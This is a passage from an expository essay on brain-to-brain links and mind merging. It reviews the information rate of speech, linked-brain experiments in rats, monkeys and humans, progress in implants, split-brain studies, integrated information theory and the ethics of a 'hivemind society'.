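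#### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

The New York Times (2024) asked Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, about the estimate. He objected that it left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

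An implant manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the answer, put a number on the bodily signals. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* divides the body into 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465 \text{ bits per second}.$$

This estimate treats each joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real joints move smoothly and often together, so the true rate must be lower. Paradromics also argues that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to give a blind person an implant that conveys more than a camera that describes scenes aloud, but two people working on a proof do not need to exchange their posture or what they see.

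A better reason for doubt is that all these rates describe what people do with ordinary bodies and tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain could contain a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, whose size nobody has measured. He still expects the benefit of extra electrodes to shrink, because a computer can decode only some of the activity a device records, and a person can use or confirm still less. The early gains come from bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. After that, speed depends increasingly on how fast the person forms the next thought.

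### What words leave out

The connection between the two halves of a brain has a far higher capacity than speech. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, put the number of nerve fibres in the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the halves, at 200 to 250 million. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits about 10 bits a second. If every fibre carried that much independently, the two halves could exchange at least 2 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times the rate of spoken English. The real figure is probably much lower, because many fibres carry overlapping signals.

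People type at 10 bits a second even though a large bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, connects the two halves of their brain. Slow behaviour therefore does not show that the parts of the brain producing it need to exchange little information. A link that carried only finished decisions would gain little from being faster than speech, but one that let two brains work out a decision together might need a great deal of capacity. However, people whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut still cope with most everyday tasks, so it may matter less to general ability than its size suggests.

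Sotala and Valpola give an example of what a richer link could add. A phenomenon in economics might resemble one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. An economist and a physicist could find the resemblance by explaining their fields to each other at length, but first they would have to suspect that it was worth the time. If the economist could draw on the physicist's knowledge as easily as on his own, he might notice the resemblance at once.

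This difficulty is why Stasser and Titus's students failed in the hidden-profile experiment. More capacity would help only if relevant knowledge reached the other person without anyone choosing to send it. But as Jiang points out, a brain also contains words a person is considering, actions they will cancel and feelings they would not express. Requiring the sender to approve each item would slow the link towards the speed of speech. Without any approval, the receiver would have to sort useful ideas from everything else, and the sender would lose control over what they disclose.

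### Experiments that link brains

Researchers have already sent signals between brains, though at very low rates. In most of the experiments below, the receiver had to choose between two equally likely answers. If a fraction $q$ of the choices were right, and both kinds of mistake were equally common, each choice carried

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits from sender to receiver. Guessing, with $q = 0.5$, carries nothing, and perfect accuracy carries one bit.

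#### Rats

Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues (2013), in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, linked pairs of rats. A light showed the first rat, the encoder, which of two levers to press. Electrodes recorded its motor cortex as it chose, and a computer compared this activity with recordings from earlier trials and converted it into electrical pulses. The pulses went to the motor cortex of a second rat, the decoder, which could not see the light. The researchers had already trained the decoder to press one lever after many pulses and the other after few. It chose correctly in at most about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

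In a second task, the encoder used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was wide or narrow, and the decoder had to pick the matching water port. It chose correctly about 65 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the link carried about 0.12 bits per choice in the first task and 0.07 in the second. When the researchers sent artificial pulses to the decoder without using the encoder's brain, it got about 78 per cent right. Much of the error in the first task therefore arose in writing the message or acting on it, not in reading the encoder's brain.

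The encoder received an extra reward when its partner succeeded. The researchers reported that after the decoder made mistakes, the encoder's behaviour and brain activity changed in ways that made its signal clearer. This suggests that both senders and receivers can adapt to a link. But the encoder already had the answer, so the pair could not outperform the encoder alone. A light in the decoder's own cage would have indicated the correct lever much better than the link did.

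In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains* (2015), Pais-Vieira and colleagues extended the method to groups of up to four rats. One task imitated a weather forecast. A computer turned rising or falling temperature and air pressure into patterns of stimulation and read the rats' cortical responses. It then used some of those responses to stimulate another rat, whose own response stood for a higher or lower chance of rain. The network was right about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. The researchers had assigned a meaning to each pattern, and the rats knew nothing about weather.

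The researchers reported that their networks did as well as single rats or better across several tasks. This does not yet show that linking made the rats more intelligent, because four rats provide more neurons to record from than one. A fairer baseline would be the same four rats without any link, with a computer pooling their separate responses.

#### Monkeys

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Arjun Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had two or three monkeys move one virtual arm towards a target. Each monkey watched a screen while electrodes recorded its brain activity, and a computer combined the signals. In one arrangement, two monkeys contributed equally to the arm's movement across the screen. In another, one controlled left and right while the other controlled up and down. With three monkeys, the arm moved in three dimensions, and each monkey influenced two of those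 dimensions.

The groups improved with practice, and activity in the different brains became more closely correlated. The score was how often the arm reached the target, which has no simple chance level, unlike a two-way choice. The monkeys were connected only through what they saw and the rewards they received, so no signal passed directly from one brain to another. The three-monkey task shows that the animals could share control, but because no monkey controlled all three dimensions, it doesn't test whether the group would beat its best member working alone.

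#### Three people playing a simple game

In *BrainNet*, Linxing Jiang, Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2019) linked people's brains without surgery. Groups of three played a game similar to Tetris, in which the only decision was whether to rotate a falling block. Two senders could see the whole screen, but the third person, the receiver, could not see where the block had to fit. To answer yes or no, each sender looked at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which rate appeared in their brain activity.

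A magnetic coil passed each sender's answer to the receiver's visual cortex. A pulse strong enough to make the receiver see a brief flash of light meant "rotate", and no flash meant "leave it". The receiver then made a choice, which was read from a similar scalp recording. The senders saw the result and could advise the receiver again before the block fell. Five groups played 16 rounds each and made the right decision 81.25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

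That accuracy corresponds to about 0.3 bits per decision, and each decision took many seconds. The linked group did no better than its best-informed member would have done alone, or than the same people would have done by talking. A sender who controlled the block directly would almost never have been wrong, and three people talking could have made the decision with one word.

The researchers also made one sender unreliable by sometimes reversing that person's answers. Receivers learned to trust the other sender more, using only the flashes they received. A group can judge much better if it can tell which members are reliable. People already do this when they talk, and the experiment shows that they can also do it over a brain link, but it doesn't show that the link improves on conversation.

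#### Votes weighted by brain signals

The most favourable results come from experiments that record brain activity without sending signals into the brain. In *Enhancement of Group Perception via a Collaborative Brain–Computer Interface* (2017), Davide Valeriani, Riccardo Poli and Caterina Cinel showed ten people a crowded display for a quarter of a second, and each person decided alone whether a target was present. A computer used brain activity recorded from the scalp, eye movements and response time to estimate each person's confidence. The researchers then combined the individual answers into decisions for groups of different sizes, giving more weight to the more confident people.

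For most group sizes, these weighted votes were significantly more accurate than ordinary majority votes by the same people. But the signals were used only to estimate people's confidence, which had already helped Bahrami's pairs, and the weighting does not correct mistakes that everyone shares.

The same three researchers compared the method with communication in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain–Computer Interface* (2017). Weighting votes by brain signals and response times produced better group decisions than majority voting or weighting by the confidence people reported. Letting people communicate through a computer raised individual error rates by almost half and made reported confidence useless as a guide to who was right. The best decisions came from groups whose members did not communicate and whose votes the computer weighted.

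These experiments give direct evidence that a group can do better with brain signals than with one form of communication, but that communication was brief and under time pressure, unlike the free discussion in Bahrami's experiments. The main comparisons also don't show how Valeriani's groups would have done against their best observer. The result supports using brain signals to pool quick judgements, such as whether something appeared on a screen, but it gives little evidence about problems that require people to combine ideas.

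### The translation problem

In every experiment that stimulated a brain, researchers chose a simple signal and gave it a meaning beforehand. Sharing an idea would be far harder, because brains have no common code for ideas. Which neurons become active when a person thinks of inflation depends on how their brain developed and what they have learned. If a computer copied that pattern into the corresponding place in another brain, it would activate neurons with different connections, and the second person would probably experience noise.

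Bostrom uses this objection in *Superintelligence* to argue against expecting much from brain implants. Computer programs can exchange files because their designers agreed on standard formats, but each brain forms its own representations of high-level ideas. Two brains therefore need translation, or at least a long period in which each learns what the other's signals mean.

Differences between bodies make physical skills even harder to transfer. Jiang considers copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex to another's. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the first pianist's. An implant might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but it could not install the skill like a file. Jiang leaves open whether factual or abstract knowledge would be easier to write into a brain.

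#### Can brains learn each other's code?

Sotala and Valpola reply that the cortex is very good at learning to use unfamiliar signals. When surgeons redirected fibres from the eyes of young animals to the area of the cortex that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. Mice born with an added gene for a third light-sensitive pigment could distinguish new colours. Some adults have learned to perceive images from a camera that stimulates their tongue. Rats with electrodes in two parts of the cortex have learned to control the output of one using feedback sent to the other.

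The surgical example comes from early development, when brains are most adaptable. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that specialised adult areas lose much of this flexibility, and that adults with damage to the area for colour vision can permanently stop seeing colour. The tongue experiments show that adults can still learn a new code, but that code describes a scene, and they can check its structure by moving the camera. They would have fewer ways to check the meaning of a signal that came from another person's half-formed thought.

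Bostrom accepts that a brain might learn to interpret a new stream of signals from an implant, much as an infant learns to use its eyes. But he questions the benefit of the implant, because if the brain can find the meaning in any regular pattern, a screen can show it the same pattern without surgery. In the tongue experiments, adults learned to use a new signal through an ordinary sense organ, which supports his point.

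This is a strong argument against using wires to send information into a brain, but a weaker one against using them to read information out. People can see more than they can understand, but they can type or say only what they have managed to express. Any large advantage of a link is therefore likely to come from reading thoughts that the sender cannot put into words. The receiver might then be able to see or hear the result, in which case only the sender would need an implant and the receiver could use a screen.

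A computer could also do some of the translating. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct the gist of stories from brain scans, after each volunteer had listened to stories for 16 hours. A program trained on one person worked poorly on another. By 2025 Tang and Huth could adapt it to a new person with about an hour of scans, made while that person heard the same stories or watched the same silent films as the original volunteer. This shows that brains share enough structure for a machine to match some of their patterns. But the program recovers only the rough meaning of material that the volunteers could easily have described, which is much less than the unspoken expertise in Sotala and Valpola's example.

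Cache-to-Cache also relied on a trained translator between two language models. A computer translating between brains would have to keep adjusting, because both brains change as people learn.

### How many connections a link would need

Benson-Tilsen, in the overview he wrote as tsvibt, roughly estimates how many connections a useful brain link would need. He first considers linking distant parts of one person's brain through electrodes. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Because it uses a lot of energy and space, he infers that fast communication between distant areas matters for thinking. He puts current implants at under 10,000 connections and guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million.

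Benson-Tilsen guesses that a link between two people might need "a couple ooms fewer" connections, meaning about a hundredfold fewer, or about 10,000. That is close to the limit he gives for current technology, so he thinks the experiment is worth trying. He offers no calculation for the reduction. Sotala and Valpola suggest at least millions, but their estimate is for merging two minds, whereas his is for two people who stay separate and communicate better. Both estimates rest on comparisons with natural brain wiring, not on experiments in problem-solving.

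Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a link would improve philosophical problem-solving, but he expects it to be faster and less work than speech, and perhaps to expose mental events that people cannot describe. He also warns that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so inserting millions could do serious harm. Another problem he identifies is that neurons joined by a natural connection often regulate each other, which a pair of electrodes would not reproduce. If the brain needs that feedback to learn, adding more wires might not be enough.

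### Where implants stand

Brain implants have made the most progress in replacing lost abilities. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is about 5 bits a second on their assumptions about English.

Neuralink's human implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In May 2024, the company reported that its first volunteer, who is paralysed, could select targets on a screen at 8 bits a second, while its own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. Some of his threads had pulled out of the brain soon after surgery, which reduced the number of working electrodes and slowed him down. Engineers then changed how the software processed the remaining signals, and he became faster than before. His results support Jiang's view that useful communication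 does not simply rise with the number of electrodes, and they fit Zheng and Meister's prediction about Musk. By January 2026, Neuralink reported 21 people in its trials.

Science Corporation, founded by the former Neuralink president Max Hodak, has its strongest results in sending signals into the nervous system. Its PRIMA implant places 378 light-sensitive pixels under a damaged retina, and special glasses project images onto them. In a trial published in October 2025, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year had a meaningful improvement in reading letters. The retina is unusually easy to send signals to because neighbouring points in the image stimulate neighbouring cells, but an implant for sharing ideas would have no such map to follow. The company is also developing a device that carries living neurons, which it hopes will grow connections into the brain without destroying tissue as electrodes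 do.

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It aims to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. This approach could avoid much of the damage that worries Benson-Tilsen if it worked, but the announcement described a research programme, not a working human implant.

The number of electrodes in brain implants tested in people has grown slowly. A well-known implant from 2006 had 96, and Neuralink's first in 2024 had 1,024, an increase of about elevenfold in 18 years. If that pace continued, a single implant would reach 10,000 in the early 2040s and a million in the 2070s. Two devices are too few for a reliable forecast, and several implants in one person would raise the total sooner. Columbia University engineers and their partners have put 65,536 electrodes on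 one chip that rests on the brain's surface, although it can record from only 1,024 at a time.

A link between two people also needs to both read from and write to each brain, and each person may need months to learn the other's signals. Researchers could test whether the effort was worthwhile by giving the pair problems that neither could solve alone, then comparing how well they do using the link with how well they do talking for the same amount of time.

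## Merging several minds into one: when a group becomes a single thinker

Brain links have so far carried signals between minds that stayed separate. A link with far more connections might join its users into a single thinker. The size of that change depends on how much ordinary groups already think as one.

### Groups that may already think

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy helicopter carrier worked out their position near land. Lookouts on each side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone. A recorder wrote the numbers in a log, and a plotter drew each direction as a line on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No sailor did the whole calculation, and part of it took place on the chart and in the instruments. Hutchins helped develop distributed cognition, the view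 that people and tools together do some thinking that no one person does alone.

Hutchins's most striking evidence came when the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour, and the team had to work out each direction by adding four numbers by hand. At first they divided the arithmetic haphazardly and made mistakes. After about thirty directions, they had settled into an efficient routine that nobody had planned. He argued that the team found this routine before any of its members understood it.

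Hutchins also studied airline pilots with Tove Klausen. Sotala's *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* (2009) explains that experienced pilots listen while the captain talks to flight control, and begin changing altitude before the conversation ends. If the captain mishears an instruction, the co-pilot can repeat it, so the crew can retain information that one member missed.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about individuals in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it, it is part of his memory. They saw no reason in principle why another person could not play the same role,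 as when one partner in a close couple relies on the other's memory.

The philosopher Robert Rupert objects that we don't need a group mind to explain what such groups do. Each sailor sees, understands and decides, and the sailors pass each other messages. He argues that this, together with the tools they use, already explains everything the group does.

Georg Theiner, another philosopher, replies that explaining a whole by its parts does not make the whole unreal, just as a person still has a memory even though neurons explain it. He asks whether a group's ability depends on how its members are organised, and one of his examples is couples who share the work of remembering. In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues gave memory tasks to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. The couples remembered more than the strangers when no one was told which topics to remember. When the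 researchers assigned topics to each person, the couples did worse than the strangers, probably because the instructions clashed with how they already divided the work.

Rupert is right that these cases don't require an additional mind beyond those of the members. But Wegner's results show that knowing two people's separate memories is not enough to predict how well they will remember together. If so, the difference between one mind and many is a matter of degree. Brains and ships' crews both have many specialised parts, but the connections within a brain are much faster.

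*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen, measures this difference along two axes. Rational unity is how far members share beliefs, goals, intentions and reasoning. Phenomenological unity is how far they share experiences, such as sights or feelings. A navigation team has considerable rational unity while plotting a position, but its members do not see through each other's eyes.

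According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl goes further. He believes superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that people cannot do alone. By that standard, the navigation team might qualify too. Bostrom's stricter definition would exclude all of these groups.

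### Coalescence and the exocortex

Sotala and Valpola use the term "coalescence" for joining two or more minds so closely that each can consciously access whatever the others can. They allow for degrees. People might exchange information only occasionally, copy memories while continuing to think separately, or share a single stream of thought.

The most direct method would be the reverse of a split-brain operation. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and on the traditional view this leaves two minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola reason that connecting two people's brains about as richly as those halves are normally connected would probably produce one mind. If the connection were later removed, there would be two minds again, and neither could access the other's knowledge. Sotala and Valpola therefore consider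 this method possible but not ideal.

They prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that would work with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. Each person would first learn to use their own exocortex, and engineers would then connect the devices. The proposal depends on three assumptions.

Sotala and Valpola assume that most of the cortex runs variations of one general algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. Their main evidence is that the cortex can learn to handle unfamiliar signals, as it did in young animals after surgeons redirected their visual fibres. This shows that the cortex is flexible, but not what the algorithm is.

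They also assume that neuroscientists already understand fairly well how the cortex produces attention, and they rely on a model called biased competition. For example, the brain areas that process an ambiguous drawing could settle on either a duck or a rabbit. If neighbouring areas are already active with thoughts of ponds, their signals favour the duck. As areas influence each other in this way, they come to represent the same thing, and the person attends to it. They argue that an exocortex that could both send and receive such influence would become part of the same mind.

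This looks like the most optimistic of the three assumptions. In Carroll's *Christof Koch on Consciousness and Integrated Information* (2025), the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes an experiment that directly compared two leading theories of consciousness. By 2023 the researchers had agreed that neither was completely correct, but they still disagreed about which parts of the cortex matter most. Sotala and Valpola's proposal would require engineers to understand the mechanism of attention in considerable detail, though not to have a full theory of consciousness.

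Finally, they assume that the cortex can move information from one area to another without special help. The brain first forms long-term memories in the hippocampus and gradually transfers them to the cortex without people noticing. Some mammals sleep with half of the brain at a time, and the sleeping half does not remember what happened while it slept until both halves have been awake together. These examples make it plausible that memories could spread to an exocortex, but in both cases the memories move along connections that evolved for the purpose.

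Merging would take time even if all three assumptions held. Sotala and Valpola expect the brain and the exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn each other's signals. They suggest a standard interface that would work like a shared language, taking a long time to learn but then letting two strangers link at once. If a thousand people had each spent two years learning the interface, they could all connect in an afternoon, so gradual learning by individuals could lead to a sudden change in how closely they were linked.

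Software minds could avoid many of the biological obstacles to merging. If engineers could copy two people's brains into a computer, they could add a connection between the copies as easily as within one of them, and try again from a saved version if it failed. Sotala argued in 2009 that societies of such minds would merge because those that shared information fastest would outcompete the rest. Copies of one mind would have an advantage, since they would trust each other and a method of merging that worked for two would work for all. But Sotala's argument assumes that merging makes minds more productive.

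### What a merged pair would gain

Suppose the economist in Sotala and Valpola's example studies bank panics, and the physicist knows how very cold water freezes. Pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until an ice crystal grows past a critical size, after which ice spreads quickly. Knowing this might help the economist model how a few withdrawals become a bank run, but neither of them has a reason to bring up ice with the other.

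If a physicist and an economist each know 5,000 ideas that might be useful, there are 25 million pairs of ideas to consider. At six minutes an idea, the physicist would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, to explain everything, and the economist would still have to notice the one pair that mattered. If their minds merged, thinking about a financial panic might call up the physicist's memory of ice, much as one memory reminds a person of another.

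That would be a large gain, but a person who has both pieces of knowledge may still not connect them. In the late 1960s the economist Fischer Black derived an equation for the value of a stock option. He had a degree in physics but, as he recalled in 1989, did not recognise the equation as a version of the heat equation, which physicists knew how to solve. He put the problem aside and later found the formula with Myron Scholes by another route. If Black had shown the equation to a working physicist, the physicist might have recognised it immediately.

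Another difficulty is that, in Sotala and Valpola's account, brain areas learn each other's signals by being active together, and neither the economist nor the physicist has ever thought about bank panics and ice at the same time. Their link might still carry general features the two ideas share, such as a small disturbance that spreads, but nobody knows whether it would do so reliably enough to bring the right memory to mind.

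Sotala and Valpola also expect merging to make people cooperate better. Members of a group often do less than their share and hope others will do the work. A merged mind would have a single set of goals, which would remove one important obstacle to coordination. However, Kim and colleagues found that teams of identical AI agents, which have no such conflict of interest, still did much worse than a single agent when each step depended on the last.

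#### One focus of attention

People can consciously attend to very little at once. Sotala and Valpola cite an experiment in which people concentrating on a basketball often failed to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking through the game. They think a biological brain cannot support several conscious streams of attention, so two directly connected brains would probably share one. The pair would have twice the knowledge but might lose the ability to work on two things at the same time.

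Two separate people would need 525 hours to finish a 1,000-hour job if 950 of those hours could be divided between them. A merged pair with one focus of attention would have to work 1.9 times as fast as one person to match that. If the job couldn't be divided at all, any increase in speed or insight would make the merged pair better than two separate people. In the formula for group performance, $P = f(n, c, a)$, merging two people reduces the number of minds $n$ from two to one, so it is worthwhile only if it raises ability $a$ enough to compensate. Complete merging is therefore also a form of individual enhancement, although the enhanced individual is a new one.

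Split-brain patients offer some direct evidence of this tradeoff. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues asked people to search for a target among other shapes. When the shapes were spread across both sides of the display, split-brain patients searched at a faster rate than people with intact brains, apparently because each half of the brain searched its own side. Cutting the link between the halves had increased parallel work on this narrow task, but it does not double attention in general. Earlier experiments had found that such patients still had only one focus of attention when a cue indicated where to look.

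Sotala and Valpola hope that an exocortex could give merged minds several streams of attention with one shared memory. Each stream would need its own pattern of activity, and the device would have to keep these patterns from interfering while combining what each stream learned. Sotala and Valpola do not describe how. Such a system would keep the benefits of parallel work but would look more like a very close team than a single thinker.

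#### Signal delay across a larger brain

The parts of one mind also have to exchange signals quickly. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that a biological brain can be at most 0.11 cubic metres if a signal must cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A sphere of that volume is about 60 centimetres across, which is much larger than a human brain but too small to hold a crowd of people.

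An electronic link avoids most of this delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Signals are often estimated to take between 10 and 30 milliseconds to cross from one half of a human brain to the other. Two people 2,000 kilometres apart could therefore have a cable delay of 10 milliseconds, no longer than the delay between the two halves of one brain. Between London and Sydney, the cable delay would be at least 85 milliseconds each way. The equipment for reading and writing brain signals would add further delay.

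With longer delays, each brain would probably do more of the urgent work by itself. In 1994 James Ringo and colleagues suggested that the two halves of large brains specialise because they take too long to exchange signals, so each half has to handle fast tasks alone. If the same thing happened in a merged group, its members would gradually go back to dividing the work.

### What split brains show about unity

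One idea for merging two brains is to reverse a split-brain operation. Each half of the brain controls the opposite hand and receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point they are looking at. The left half also usually produces speech.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient known as Joe who saw the word "Texas" flashed on his left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he couldn't explain why. In another experiment Joe guessed a number aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to guide him to the one it had seen. He looked like two people playing a game, though he may have known the number all along and used the gestures to help him find the word.

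Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem like one person. They behave normally with others and say they feel unchanged. In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) also found more unity in laboratory tests than the traditional account allows. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could not compare an image on the left with one on the right. But wherever an object appeared in their field of view, they could report it and indicate where it was, and often what it was, using either hand or words. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

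These results have several other possible explanations. Deeper connections between the two halves survive the operation, and each half has some control over both arms. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argue that one half can also pass hints to the other through small movements, such as a slight turn of the eyes. If they are right, two minds could learn to cooperate so well that they looked like one. De Haan and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides, agreed that the evidence could not yet settle the question.

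*Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of one patient, suggests that the two halves of the brain can sometimes cooperate slowly even when they cannot do so automatically. The patient was very poor at matching two images shown on opposite sides, although he felt confident in his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from both sides.

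A new group of German patients has strengthened the case for two minds. According to abstracts from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller and colleagues gave some of them a version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, because a patient who glances at an image shows it to both halves of the brain. The researchers found no sign of unified control after a complete cut. At the same meeting, de Haan continued to argue for one conscious agent from the evidence of the earlier patients. Those patients had had many years to adapt, which may explain some of the difference.

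Surprisingly, patients whose surgeons had left some fibres of the corpus callosum in place showed no signs of disconnection (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, 2025). *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes one man who kept only about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum because his surgeon had to stop early. Six years later, activity in the two halves of his brain was as closely coordinated as in other people.

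This suggests that two brains might need far fewer connections to work as one than the whole corpus callosum contains. But the two halves of the man's brain had developed together and had decades to adapt to each other's signals before the operation. Miller thinks the man's brain then rerouted those signals through the remaining fibres, probably within the first year. Two strangers' brains would have to learn to work together without that shared history.

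The same study comes closest to providing evidence of a threshold in link capacity, since performance was normal with just a centimetre of fibres but impaired with none. However, too few patients fall between these cases to show whether coordination fails suddenly or gradually. Miller's group does not know whether a critical number of fibres exists.

### When would two subjects become one?

Some theorists do expect a sudden change, at least in consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which uses a quantity called $\Phi$ to measure how much a system as a whole affects its own past and possible future states, beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory, when several overlapping systems could be conscious, only the one with the highest $\Phi$ is.

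Suppose two people's brains each have a $\Phi$ of 100. Engineers connect them and keep adding fibres, so that the joint system's $\Phi$ slowly rises. At 99 there are still two conscious people who influence each other. At 101 the joint system has the highest value, and there is one. In general, the two merge when

$$\Phi_{AB} > \max(\Phi_A, \Phi_B).$$

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe the same change in reverse. They predict that if traffic through a person's corpus callosum fell gradually, at some point a tiny further reduction would split one experience into two. In an interview with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor (Mind Matters, 2025), Koch says that if enough fibres connected his brain to Egnor's, both men would disappear and leave one conscious mind with two mouths and four arms.

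Nobody can yet test this directly. *When do parts form wholes?*, a paper on integrated information, notes that researchers cannot currently calculate $\Phi$ exactly for any realistic biological system. Koch believes the German patients support the theory, since a complete cut seems to produce two minds and a nearly complete one does not. Their behaviour is consistent with his prediction, but one would also expect it if a few remaining fibres were enough to carry the information the tasks required.

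#### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Egnor replied to Koch that the experiment had already happened naturally. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that pass sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each girl can sense some of what the other sees, feels and tastes. Susan Dominus, who visited the family for a 2011 magazine article, reported that Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

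The girls have different personalities and opinions, and the ketchup story suggests that they can share a sensation but react to it differently. This is good evidence that two people can share experiences without becoming one person. Their case also shows that human brains connected since before birth can learn to use each other's signals.

The twins do not refute Koch's prediction, because their connection may be too weak, or in the wrong place, for the joint system to have a higher $\Phi$ than each girl's own brain. Mind Matters, whose publisher, the Discovery Institute, is known for promoting intelligent design, presents them as a challenge to the prediction. Researchers have published few controlled tests of what the twins share, and none shows them solving problems better than two separate people would.

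#### Why fewer subjects would not mean more ability

Even if the theory is correct, the sudden change would be in the number of conscious subjects, not in intelligence. Just before the merger, the two brains would already be exchanging almost as much information as just after it. If adding one fibre to a million took them past the threshold, any problem they could solve afterwards should have been almost as easy before.

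Koch told Carroll that consciousness is about being, such as being in love or seeing something, while intelligence is about planning and acting. But he and Tononi think integrated information tends to accompany ability. They describe simulated creatures that evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and the better adapted creatures had more integrated information. Koch suggests that bringing sights, sounds and memories together helps an animal notice coincidences. This would make ability rise along with integration, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden gain at the moment two minds become one.

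Split-brain patients illustrate the same point in reverse. All of Miller's patients, including those with complete cuts, scored within the normal range on standard tests of mental function. If the operation really turned one mind into two, the change made surprisingly little difference to their general ability. Standard tests may miss some losses in the exchange of information between the two halves of the brain, because patients can look around and let both halves see the problem. But researchers can measure those losses without knowing how many minds are present.

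### A unified intellect and a hivemind society

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses merging in terms of ability. He suggests that if a collective intelligence became more and more closely integrated, it might eventually become a unified intellect, a single large mind. In this way a collective superintelligence could become a quality superintelligence. He describes integration as increasing gradually, and does not say how much would be needed to produce a single mind.

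His suggestion connects the two programmes, since people could begin by linking ordinary minds and end with one greatly enhanced mind. But integration alone would not ensure higher-quality thinking. A merged group would also have to think of things that its members could not work out by talking to each other, and nobody has yet demonstrated this with linked brains.

Danaher and Petersen ask whether people should want such a merger. They define a hivemind broadly as a group whose members together form a further agent that matters morally. In the narrow sense, the members dissolve into the group and no longer matter separately. They argue that even the narrow kind could be desirable because it would allow greater intimacy, weaken selfishness and perhaps give people a part in something that outlives them.

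Danaher and Petersen's other main argument is that merging minds would help people solve problems. Humans have always depended on shared knowledge, and modern research increasingly needs large teams in which no one understands everything. They conclude that people will need more rational unity to keep making progress. But large teams already manage without merging, and their success partly depends on members knowing and trying different things. When Derex and Boyd let all members of a group see each other's solutions, the group lost the variety it needed. A hivemind would have to preserve that variety while sharing everything, and Danaher and Petersen do not explain how.

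Some philosophers think people could not easily give up their individuality. Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to act as one agent because they have only one body and cannot follow every impulse at once. Tim Christie adds that human beings, unlike the bees in a hive, are separate organisms, and that human morality depends on this. Korsgaard and Christie accept Danaher and Petersen's reply that technology could change both conditions. Danaher and Petersen also suggest that a hivemind could simply be a larger individual. But if Korsgaard is right, two merged people would have less practical need than one person to agree on a single plan, because their two bodies could act in different places.

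Others point to the suffering under political regimes that placed the group above the individual. Danaher and Petersen answer that communist governments did not try to create a single mind, and that nobody should be forced to join one. Some also worry that consenting to lose one's individuality is like agreeing to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen think a complete merger is closer to suicide or voluntary euthanasia, because a slave loses freedom but is still a person, whereas no separate person would remain after the merger. David Lyreskog, who writes on practical ethics, warns that linking brains may also change how people understand responsibility. If a merged group did something harmful, for example, it could be hard to say whose decision it was.

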